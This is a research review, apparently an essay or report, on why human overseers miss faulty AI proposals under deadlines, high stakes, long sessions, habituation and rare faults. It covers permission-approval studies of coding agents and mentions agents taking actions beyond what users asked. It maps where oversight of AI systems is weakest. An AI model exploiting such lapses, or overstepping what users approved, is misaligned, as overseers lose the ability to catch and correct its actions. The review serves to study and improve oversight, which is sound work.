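Suppose the overseer keeps a running estimate of the odds that a proposal is faulty. The odds start at 1 to 1, a strange pressure reading raises them, and a normal one lowers them. When she has plenty of time, she intervenes if the odds reach 9 to 1 and accepts if they fall to 1 to 9. If she weighs each piece of evidence correctly, she is right 90% of the time. With a short deadline, she might settle for odds of 3 to 1 in either direction and be right 75% of the time. If her decisions averaged 16 seconds with the higher threshold, they would average 5 with the lower one.

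Now suppose she treats the AI's proposal as a reason to think the action is sound, so that the odds of a fault start at 1 to 2. If A is the threshold and r is the starting odds, written as a fraction, then:

catch rate = (A − 1/r) / (A − 1/A)

false-alarm rate = (r − 1/A) / (A − 1/A)

| Threshold | Catch rate, no head start | Catch rate, AI has a head start | False-alarm rate, no head start | False-alarm rate, AI has a head start |
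|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 (unhurried) | 90% | 79% | 10% | 4% |
| 3 to 1 (hurried) | 75% | 38% | 25% | 6% |

The head start lowers her catch rate by 11 percentage points when she is unhurried and by more than 37 when she is hurried. The drop is larger when she is hurried because she accepts at a lower threshold. Starting at 1 to 2 takes her almost two thirds of the way to that threshold, compared with about a third of the way to the unhurried one, so she needs only a little more reassurance before she accepts.

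The deadline makes her worse at telling faulty proposals from sound ones whether or not there is a head start, but it makes her more reluctant to intervene only when there is one. In that case, her sensitivity (d′) falls from 2.5 to 1.2, and her criterion (c), which reflects how suspicious she must be before she intervenes, rises from 0.46 to 0.93.

Giving the AI a head start can be reasonable, because most proposals are sound. It does harm when it is larger than the AI's record justifies, or when a miss loses much more than a false alarm. The formulas also assume that evidence arrives in small steps and that she always reaches a threshold before the decision window closes.

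None of the experiments on AI advice described below estimated thresholds or starting points from people's choices. *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025) used a model of this kind to simulate the effect of time pressure on how long people take to answer maths questions, but its AI adjusted the pressure and didn't recommend answers. The experiments with AI advice test the model's predictions that, under time pressure, people on their own decide faster and less accurately, and advice influences them more. That influence is a form of anchoring, and Swaroop and colleagues note that people under time pressure may stop adjusting away from an anchor too early.

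### Faces seen for two, five or ten seconds

Hua and colleagues tested both predictions in a face-matching experiment. Each of the 129 participants saw pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and said whether they showed the same person. They then saw a simulated face-recognition system's decision and could change their answer. The unaided figures below are calculated from the reported averages.

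| Viewing time | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the aid | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

People working alone were less accurate when they had less time, and the aid made up for more than half of the loss. They also changed their answers more often with two seconds than with ten, which Hua and colleagues interpret as greater reliance on the aid.

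Hurried people may have changed their answers more often because they were wrong more often to begin with, and so disagreed more often with an aid that was nearly always right. Dividing the changed answers by the initial mistakes roughly allows for this and gives 48%, 49% and 46% for the three viewing times. By that measure, people were about equally likely to give way to the aid whether they had two seconds or ten.

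The aid alone was right on 92.3% of trials, so people would have scored better at every viewing time by accepting all its decisions. When the aid was wrong, its advice lowered accuracy relative to the unaided figure by 44% at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten. Participants switched to the aid's wrong answer on 138 of the 774 trials where it erred. Together, these figures suggest that they ended up with the right answer on only about a quarter of those trials.

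The larger drops at two and five seconds look like the time-pressure effect Hua and colleagues predicted, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The aid made only two errors at each viewing time, too few to rule out a real effect. The experiment shows that people let through many of the aid's errors, but not whether they let through more when they have less time to look.

The study also limited time in a particular way, by removing the photographs before the aid's decision appeared, so participants couldn't look again at a face after learning that the aid disagreed. Participants who had called their first answer a guess switched to the aid's wrong answer in 33% of cases, compared with 7% for those who had felt sure. An officer at passport control usually still has the traveller and the passport in front of her, so she can look again when the aid disagrees. Hua and colleagues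 cite target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues tested 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, on a task from pathologists' own work. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images alone, then the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside them. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

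One kind of DNA test needs tumour cells to make up at least 25% of a sample, so an estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, an expert who had been right without the AI moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The countdown did not make this more frequent, as it happened in 19 of the 280 estimates made with the countdown and 19 of the 280 made without it.

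When they did abandon one, their new estimate was off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe. But each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely, so the difference could easily be chance.

*Stuck on Suggestions*, a fuller analysis of the same experiment, found firmer evidence by using nearly all the estimates. On average, the experts moved 48% of the way towards the AI's figure without the countdown and 54% with it. If an expert alone would say 20% and the AI says 60%, the final answer would be about 39% without the countdown and about 42% with it. The shift is statistically significant but modest, and it fits the idea that people adjust less from an anchor when hurried.

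The AI still helped overall. When the experts worked without it, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. With the AI, their average error was 11.7 points when there was no countdown and 12.2 when there was one. Everyone did the AI round second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Some of the 38 overturned judgments might have changed even without the AI. An expert who estimates 24% one week might estimate 27% two weeks later without any advice. To measure this variation, the experiment would have needed a group that judged the images twice without the AI, and it had none.

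### Drones, vehicles and luggage

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested even shorter deadlines in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. They gave 36 military cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether a drone should attack, with or without an AI's recommendation. Some scenarios had an obvious answer. In others, an attack would endanger civilians or infrastructure, but holding back could endanger allied troops.

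Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly did not, and 60% of the dilemmas. The researchers report no effect of the deadline on these rates. They also don't report how often participants followed wrong advice, so the study can't show whether the deadline increased over-reliance. Over-reliance could have risen without changing the overall attack rates if wrong advice led participants to attack in some cases where they shouldn't have and hold back in others where they should have attacked.

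Participants did feel slightly less responsible with the shorter deadline and with the AI. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 73.3 with 15 seconds to 70.8 with 4 seconds, and from 75.2 without the AI to 69.1 with it. They gave these ratings after seeing how each decision had turned out.

Salatino and colleagues also summarise two earlier experiments with clearer measures of error. In one, by Tatasciore and Loft (2024), participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice on assigning unmanned vehicles to missions. They detected fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds. This task is the closest match to that of the overseer in the water company's control room, who also has 12 seconds to judge ready-made proposals. The result supports the view that short deadlines cause people to miss more errors.

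In the other, by Rieger and Manzey (2022), people searched X-rays of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds. In discussing this experiment, Salatino and colleagues stress that participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations, while Rosbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short. Both can be true, since someone may follow many wrong recommendations and still follow fewer than they would with more time. Because the experiment supports both readings, it is weak evidence that deadlines cause over-reliance.

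Some researchers nevertheless treat it as settled that time pressure increases reliance on AI. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a new measure of how much people rely on AI tools when they write software. It tests the measure by comparing people who had one hour for a task with people who had four. It assumes that time pressure increases reliance, so it predicts higher scores in the one-hour group. If hurried people sometimes rely on AI less, a good measure could fail this test. And because the test assumes the effect, a measure that passes it isn't independent evidence that hurry causes reliance.

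### Advice before or after a first answer

The timing of the advice may matter as much as how long people have to decide. In the alien-medicine puzzles, Swaroop and colleagues showed some participants the AI's recommendation with the puzzle. Others had to answer before seeing it and could then revise their answer. Both groups also saw a short explanation that they could check against the rules.

In the first experiment, each of the 159 participants worked both with and without timers. Over-reliance on advice shown with the puzzle was 51% without timers and 56% with them, which wasn't a significant difference. The timers' influence carried over to the untimed work, so this comparison probably understated the effect. In the second experiment, each of the 316 participants worked only with timers or only without them. An answer scored 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for an inferior one that still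 worked, and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds, no timers | Seconds, timers | Over-reliance, no timers | Over-reliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Over-reliance here means giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or merely inferior. Under a deadline, it rose significantly, by 18 percentage points, when the advice came with the puzzle, and by 8 points when the advice came after people had given a first answer. This is the best evidence among these experiments that a deadline can make people accept more of an AI's mistakes.

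The same results show why a manager might tolerate over-reliance. People with timers scored 0.51 without AI. With the advice beside the puzzle, they scored 0.74 and were slightly faster. Asking for a first answer reduced over-reliance but added 14 seconds per puzzle without significantly improving the score. That trade would be bad if every mistake mattered equally. But the extra seconds would be justified if accepting a wrong medicine could kill the patient and a slow answer would only annoy him.

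Swaroop and colleagues then split the participants into two equal groups by how often they over-relied on the AI. The half that over-relied less scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI, even with timers running. With timers, the half that over-relied more also scored higher than people without AI, but not significantly higher than the AI alone.

Part of this comes from how the groups were formed, since every case of over-reliance is also a poor answer. The researchers therefore grouped people based on the first half of the session, compared their scores in the second half, and found much the same pattern.

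Over-reliers and other participants may also need different help. On hard puzzles with timers, over-reliers scored 55% when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The other participants scored about the same either way but took longer when they had to answer first. These comparisons come from an exploratory analysis of one set of participants, who received a random mixture of the formats, so they justify another experiment rather than giving each overseer a different screen.

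A deadline can also shorten the time before people see the AI's advice or the time after it. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and others that tested these separately. Less time before the advice did not consistently increase reliance, while less time after it usually reduced reliance, perhaps because people who had no time to reconsider stuck with their first answer. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), which considers AI for ambulance crews, summarises research on the same two phases differently. It reports that little time before the advice increases reliance, and that enough time after it helps people evaluate the advice and follow it less blindly.

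The accounts conflict, but both phases matter in practice because an overseer who runs out of time is left with her own view if she has already formed one, or with the AI's proposal if that is all she has. The water company's overseer usually has only the proposal.

### When money is at stake

Pressure can come from the consequences of a mistake as well as from the clock. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, compared the two. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered, saw the AI's verdict, and could then change their answer. Each judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes:

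- 50 cents for every correct answer;
- the same bonus, with a loss of 80 cents for every wrong answer;
- the same bonus, but only for correct answers within 30 seconds.

About a third of the participants saw only the AI's verdict. Another third also saw the words that had influenced it, highlighted in the text, and the rest saw an explanation written by a language model. The language model could write a plausible explanation for either verdict, so a plausible one was no sign that the verdict was right.

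The time limit slightly lowered accuracy and made participants who saw either kind of explanation worse at both taking correct advice and resisting wrong advice. This decline was statistically significant for the written explanations. One participant admitted to just going along with the AI in the timed cases.

The threat of losing money had mixed effects. People spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. When the advice came with highlighted words, the threat made people more likely to take correct advice and barely affected how well they resisted wrong advice. But without the threat, people shown highlighting had been worse at taking correct advice than people given no explanation, so the threat may only have undone that harm. With written explanations, the threat made people worse at both taking correct advice and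 resisting wrong advice. With no explanation, it made them somewhat worse at resisting wrong advice.

*Raising the Stakes* is less encouraging. Its 52 participants had no deadline and diagnosed an invented bone disease from images, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and the promised bonus was £1.50. In the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, the promised bonus was £4.50, and participants had to be more accurate to keep it.

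The people with more at stake took longer but were no more accurate, and they followed wrong advice more often. At low stakes, an increase of one standard deviation in decision time roughly tripled the odds that participants would keep a correct first answer when the AI contradicted it. At high stakes, the estimates imply that extra time made practically no difference. The paper suggests that people who feared a serious mistake and couldn't verify their own judgment may have deferred to the AI. The groups were small, and because the stakes combined a bonus with a frightening story, it isn't clear which of the two mattered.

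### Why the results differ

These experiments differ on whether pressure makes people accept too much, probably in large part because the AIs differed in accuracy. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people who had two seconds were right 62.8% of the time when working alone. If they and the aid had made their mistakes independently, the aid would have been right in about 88% of their disagreements, and giving way to it more often would have raised their accuracy. For the hotel reviews, Haduong and Smith chose cases so that the AI was right on exactly half, and they cite a human accuracy of 55% on such reviews. By the same calculation, the AI would have been right in only 45% of disagreements, so giving way would usually have been a mistake.

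A deadline that makes everyone follow the AI a little more can therefore improve results in one experiment and worsen them in another. Accuracy can also improve while the total loss increases, as happened with the water company's hurried overseer.

The AI systems in these experiments are also dated. Haduong and Smith used a simple classifier based on word frequencies, and the pathologists worked with a small image-recognition network built on a 2019 design. Even then, some systems were better than the ones participants saw. The face-recognition system that Hua and colleagues started with got all 78 pairs right before they added the errors. The results are evidence of how people respond to advice of a certain quality, but they don't measure how often a current AI system is wrong.

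Difficulty matters because a deadline does harm only by preventing checks that people would otherwise have done well. Extra time helps little when nobody can tell a fake review from a genuine one, or when a fault is obvious within two seconds. The harm should be greatest when a person can find the fault but needs most of the available time to do so. The alien puzzles fit this description, because all the information was on the screen but working through it took over a minute. Without AI, the timers cut people's scores by almost a quarter.

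This may also explain why money helped so little. In the threshold model, a deadline lowers the threshold and a large penalty raises it, but demanding more evidence improves a decision only if the evidence can separate sound proposals from faulty ones. People who spend longer studying an uninformative review may grow more confident in their answer, or more willing to let the AI decide, without becoming more accurate.

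"Time pressure" covers several conditions that could affect people differently. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures pressure by comparing the time available with the time required, so the same 12 seconds can count as high pressure on one task and low pressure on another.

A time limit can also make people hurry more than they need to. Haduong and Smith's participants took about 30 seconds per review without a limit but only 20 with a 30-second limit, although most of them could have taken nearly as long as usual. An overseer who rushes like this could regain some accuracy by using the time she already has, but a longer limit alone might not get her to do so.

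Stress can even push people away from the AI. *From 911 to Hospital* notes that stress may lead people to fall back on rules of thumb, delay decisions or reject correct solutions. In research on risky choices that *Cognitive Exoskeleton* cites, people under high time pressure spent more time on the negative facts, while people under low pressure preferred the positive ones. An overseer who reacted the same way might focus on what could go wrong with a proposal and halt it, which would help with faulty proposals but cause false alarms with sound ones.

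A control room manager can therefore learn only a limited amount from the average of these studies. She can learn more by comparing how often her own overseers catch the AI's errors under the actual time limit and under a longer one.

### The psychology of scarcity

A deadline is a shortage of time, and the behavioural scientists Anuj Shah, Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir argued in 2012 that shortages of different things affect the mind in similar ways. Someone who has too little money, time or anything else concentrates on the immediate need and neglects the rest. This can help, since people with little tend to use what they have carefully. But it can also lead them to meet an urgent need by borrowing what they will need later, and leave them worse off.

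In one experiment, people played a shooting game with either many or few shots per round. The players with few shots aimed more carefully. When they could borrow shots from later rounds with interest, they borrowed too many and scored worse than they would have without the offer. Since the experimenters assigned the shortage at random, the players' habits or background couldn't explain the difference.

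In 2021, O'Donnell and colleagues published a large set of replications of scarcity experiments, in which some of the original effects reappeared and others did not. Narrowed attention therefore seems a possibility worth testing, but it is not established well enough to predict what overseers will do.

The experiments on AI advice described above do not test the scarcity claim. Researchers varied how much time participants had or how much money they could lose, then measured how well participants judged the case in front of them. To test the claim, researchers would also have to measure what participants neglected while judging that case.

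In the water company's control room, the overseer could neglect later proposals by borrowing time from them. She has four proposals to check, with deadlines in 12, 20, 25 and 30 seconds, and a proper check takes 10 seconds. If she stops after 10 seconds on the first, she can also check the second and fourth by their deadlines. If she spends all 12 seconds on the first, she can't finish the second in time, and checking the third leaves too little time for the fourth, so she completes two proper checks instead of three.

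A quota on halts could narrow attention too, but people who save their halts may just be planning well. Overrides would be better evidence of narrowed attention than halts, because the quota doesn't limit them. If people with three halts in the flood study caught fewer faults by overriding than people with unlimited halts did, even in cases where an override was clearly the better choice, the quota would seem to be drawing their attention away from the cases. If they only halted less at the start and more towards the end, planning alone would explain it.

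Swaroop and colleagues use "scarcity effect" differently, to mean that people rely more on AI advice when they see it less often. In their second experiment, some participants received advice with the puzzle only on a random selection of puzzles. Without timers, they over-relied on it more than participants who received it every time. With timers, the researchers found no such difference, perhaps because time pressure had already raised over-reliance. If a system shows advice only in selected cases, overseers with time to think may examine that advice less critically because it is rare.

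## What repeated requests and long sessions do to the decision

An overseer may make hundreds of decisions in a shift. Suppose the water company's overseer has approved 300 sound proposals in six hours, and the next one is faulty. She might miss the fault because she is tired, or because she has got used to harmless requests and clicks without reading. Or she might read the proposal, feel slightly doubtful and approve it anyway, because faults almost never happen.

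These causes look alike in the company's records, since each can lower the catch rate as the shift goes on. But a break that helps a tired overseer may do little for one who approves requests out of habit. The term "approval fatigue" covers the decline in scrutiny whatever its cause, so it can lead a manager to schedule more breaks when the problem is something else.

### Tiredness from a long watch

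In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a hand step round a clock-like dial and report the rare times it jumped two steps at once. After the first half-hour, they caught fewer of the jumps. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. A telephone call provides little rest, so exhaustion can't be the whole explanation.

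Researchers still disagree about what changes in an observer over a long session. In 1963 one team concluded that people become more reluctant to report a signal, and another that they lose sensitivity, meaning they become worse at telling signals from everything else. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority of the conditions it compared. Thomson and colleagues objected that many of these tasks produce hardly any false alarms. If an observer's false-alarm rate is already close to zero, it can barely fall when she becomes more reluctant. Only her catch rate drops, which appears as lost sensitivity when the formulas are applied. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) therefore want vigilance tasks that provoke enough false alarms to measure both reluctance and sensitivity.

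A person may also go for stretches without looking. The unhurried water overseer caught 70% of faulty proposals and blocked 10% of sound ones. If she now accepts two proposals in three without reading them, she catches 23% and blocks 3%. Her measured sensitivity (d′) falls from 1.81 to 1.11 and her criterion (c) rises from 0.38 to 1.28, even though she still judges the proposals she reads equally well. To detect these lapses, researchers can vary how obvious the signals are, because someone who isn't looking misses even the obvious ones. Klein and Feltmate describe a large data set in which an apparent loss of sensitivity was explained by lapses once this method was used.

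People often begin a session expecting more signals than there are, and report fewer as they learn the true rate. This may account for part of the decline, without any failure of attention. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation.

Most vigilance research is about people who have to notice a signal for themselves. It therefore applies more directly to someone watching a running system than to someone answering approval requests, who is at least prompted when there is something to decide.

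### Habit from harmless requests

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. The definition in *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects* excludes weakening caused by tired senses or muscles, so a fully rested person can be habituated. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* reports a study in which people's attention to a repeated message dropped from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, describe a similar pattern in brain imaging, where the brain's response to an image weakens when a person sees it again.

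Two seconds may be enough for a message someone has already read, but it is harmful when the content has changed and the person doesn't notice. According to *When information security depends on font size*, people can be habituated to a warning they have never seen if it resembles familiar notifications. Approval requests are especially prone to this because a dangerous request usually appears in the same box with the same buttons as the harmless ones before it.

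In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied 112 clinicians in and around New York who received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care. With each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to act on a given reminder. That likelihood also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no difference.

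Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found no decline in how often clinicians accepted them, although a decline would be expected if reminders simply lost their effect over time. In an earlier study they cite, responses to a reminder about recruiting patients for clinical trials did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Clinicians may have been right to ignore many repeated reminders, since they might already have dealt with the matter. Ancker and colleagues couldn't check whether each of more than a million alerts was useful.

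### Faults that almost never come

Even an alert person with no habit to overcome misses more faults when faults are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

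*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their sensitivity didn't reliably change. The analysis found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and security officers. The true effect is probably smaller than the average, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. The analysis also lacked usable data for more than half of the qualifying comparisons.

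The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Such feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, so it strengthens the expectation of finding nothing. In some tasks, such as matching unfamiliar faces, the effect appeared only with feedback. When people sort items into categories without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect, leading them to put more borderline items in the rare category.

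An overseer often gets no formal feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect on her. But each time she approves a command and nothing breaks, she gets an informal signal that she was right. If harm takes weeks to appear, she gets the same signal after approving a harmful command.

People may also miss rare faults because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of the rare targets to drifting attention. If they are right, an overseer who seldom sees a fault may both demand more evidence and fail to look, and the prevalence effect partly overlaps with the lapses found in vigilance research.

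Attempts to weaken the effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, only one of which made people catch more rare targets. It used short bursts in which targets were frequent and people received feedback. It also produced more false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts mainly changed how often people thought a target would appear.

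### One dangerous request in a session

The best-known test of approval fatigue in AI oversight comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is the company's coding agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

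Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the dangerous request, a catch rate of 13.6% with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The low overall rate is better established than the explanation for the drop. Anthropic doesn't say that it randomized how many requests each tester saw before the dangerous one, so the testers who had answered 50 requests may have differed from the others from the start. Suppose careful testers catch 25% of dangerous requests and hasty ones catch 4%, no matter how many requests they have already answered. If 60% of the testers who see the dangerous request early are careful, that group catches about 17%. If hasty testers get through more requests, so that only 5% of the late group is careful, that group catches about 5%. The catch rate would then fall as Anthropic reports even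 if no one became less careful.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless requests (their false-alarm rate), so nobody can tell whether the late group was less able to recognise danger or more reluctant to refuse. If both groups refused 3% of harmless requests, sensitivity to danger fell from 0.93 to 0.24. If the early group refused 3% and the late group only 0.5%, sensitivity didn't change, and the whole drop in refusals came from greater reluctance.

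The setting could have distorted the result in either direction. Testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so some may have thought that nothing there was worth protecting. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome. It published the study to explain why an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands, would take over most approvals. An independent replication would make the result much more convincing.

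### What ordinary users approve

In Anthropic's usage data, people approve 97% of individual permission requests in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The company takes the first figure as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. That may be partly right, but most requests are probably harmless, and even an attentive user would approve nearly all of those.

People who reject four plans in ten must be reading some of them, which suggests that they may read single commands less closely. But users may also reject a plan because they prefer another way of doing the work, and a single command inside an agreed plan leaves less to disagree about. Some developers also watch the agent's output and interrupt when something looks wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for future studies, that these developers read approval requests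 less closely. If so, they exercise more oversight than their quick approvals suggest.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that automatic approval played a part in 80. Users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. A catch rate measured only on requests that people see therefore overstates how well approval protects users.

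Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review when they were short of time. According to the paper, repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. An agent that uses past approvals to decide what it may do without asking could treat careless approvals as consent.

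### Forty thousand one-minute games

In one browser game, players have 60 seconds to approve or deny commands from a coding agent, and lose points for approving threats or blocking harmless commands. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, or about ten decisions per play. The average player caught about two thirds of the threats, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study.

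Players also often blocked harmless commands, refusing three of them between 43% and 59% of the time. About a third of plays ended with a negative score. Some players caught every threat only because they blocked nearly everything.

Much of the difference between the two catch rates probably comes from how common danger was. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew they were looking for them. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous request among many ordinary ones and had no warning. If someone had a sensitivity of 1.5 in both settings and used the best criterion for each, with misses and false alarms equally bad, they would catch 62% of threats when threats made up 34% of commands, but only 3% when they made up 2%.

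This calculation doesn't justify a low catch rate in real work, where a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm. If a miss does 50 times as much harm, the same person should catch 78% of the rare threats and accept blocking 23% of harmless commands.

The studies also differ in that the game consists only of approvals, while the testers had coding to do. Greater difficulty doesn't explain the testers' low rate, because Anthropic describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous, and players missed only 11.7% of the most obviously destructive commands in the game. That fits the idea that many testers didn't read the request, or didn't think it mattered.

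Misses in the game fell over the first few commands and then rose towards the end. The scalex.dev post that introduced the game, *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, says that fatigue set in within the game's 60 seconds. That seems unlikely, because even a laboratory task that Skinner and Giesbrecht describe, which produces a vigilance decrement unusually quickly, takes about three minutes to do so. A typical play also contains only six or seven harmless commands, which leaves little time for a habit to form.

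A better explanation, which scalex.dev also mentions, is that players may rush to fit in a few more commands before the game ends. The analysis grouped plays by the number of commands completed, which depends on players' speed and also on their accuracy, because the game freezes for a few seconds after each mistake. Comparing these groups therefore can't show how a longer session would affect the same player.

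### Months of review, and fewer requests

Habit can also build up over months, too slowly for tiredness within a session to explain it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

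In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers didn't become more lenient towards everyone. Easier reviews are also an unlikely explanation, because the changes that agents submitted didn't get smaller.

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the pattern best, but they have no direct measure of code quality, and the companies behind the agents updated them during the study. If the code improved, reviewers would probably have approved more of it and had less to comment on, so the drop in comments is weaker evidence of careless reading than the paper suggests. A better test would compare how many of the approved changes later turned out to be faulty.

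*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides some evidence that people who receive fewer requests don't review them better, which suggests that the number of requests is not the main problem. In a study of 113 people without a software background, an agent carried out 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action individually. Another group set rules beforehand for kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and answered 10.9 requests on average.

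The group with rules, which received fewer requests, blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with about 60% in the group that approved everything individually. Participants in the group with rules had approved most of the excessive actions that went ahead, and few ran automatically. The two designs differed in more than the number of requests, and 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone or form a habit. Still, the result is a reason for managers to be cautious about assuming that fewer requests will get more careful answers. With seven faults in 18 actions, the task also resembled the browser game more than daily work, and participants who approved actions individually caught about the same share of faults as the game's players.

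### Telling the causes apart

*From Delegation to Action Approval* still lists as a hypothesis that people review requests less closely as a session goes on. To find out why this might happen, researchers can plant a fault in each session, vary one possible cause at a time, and randomly assign participants to the versions.

| Possible cause | What differs between groups | What stays the same | Result that would support it |
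|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | 10 or 60 minutes of work before the fault | 30 requests before the fault | Lower catch rate after 60 minutes |
| Habit | 5 or 60 harmless requests before the fault | 30 minutes of work before the fault | Lower catch rate after 60 requests |
| Rare faults | Participants hear that 1% or 20% of requests are faulty | The requests themselves | Lower catch rate among those who hear 1% |
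| Approaching deadline | Participants do or don't know when the session will end | The requests and the session length | Misses rise at the end only among those who know |

The first two comparisons also change the pace, because 30 requests in 10 minutes keep a person busier than 30 in an hour. As a further test, researchers could give some participants a break halfway through a long session and show others requests with a new layout. Tiredness is the more likely cause if only the break helps, and habit is more likely if the new layout helps as much or more. Neither result would be conclusive, since a break can interrupt a habit, and a new layout can make a tired person more alert, much as Mackworth's telephone call did.

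Habit and the expectation that faults are rare are the hardest to separate, because every harmless request strengthens both. Planting both obvious and subtle faults would help researchers tell them apart. An overseer who has stopped reading will miss both kinds about equally often, while one who reads but expects no faults should still catch most of the obvious ones. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who had just encountered a visible failure fixed hidden defects more often, but that could be either because they read more closely or because they now expected faults.

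Researchers also need to record false alarms at each stage of the session. An experiment with just over 100 people in each of two groups, about a fifth of the number Anthropic hired in total, would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 17% to 5%. Organisations can run a rougher version during live work by planting errors at random points in a shift and comparing the share caught after different numbers of hours and requests.

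## How and why overseers differ

Each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous request, so their average catch rate of 13.6% can't show whether a few testers were always careful or all of them were occasionally careful. Players of the browser game each faced several threats, and scalex.dev reports that 7% approved every command while 35.2% caught every threat. Only 20.8% of all players caught every threat while blocking at most one in five harmless commands, so about two in five of those who caught every threat did so partly by blocking too much.

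Some of this spread is due to luck. A typical play contained three or four threats. If every player had caught each threat with the same two-thirds probability, between 19% and 29% of plays would have ended with every threat caught. But luck is a poor explanation for the players who approved everything. An average player would miss all three threats in a play with three less than 4% of the time, and approving everything also requires approving every harmless command.

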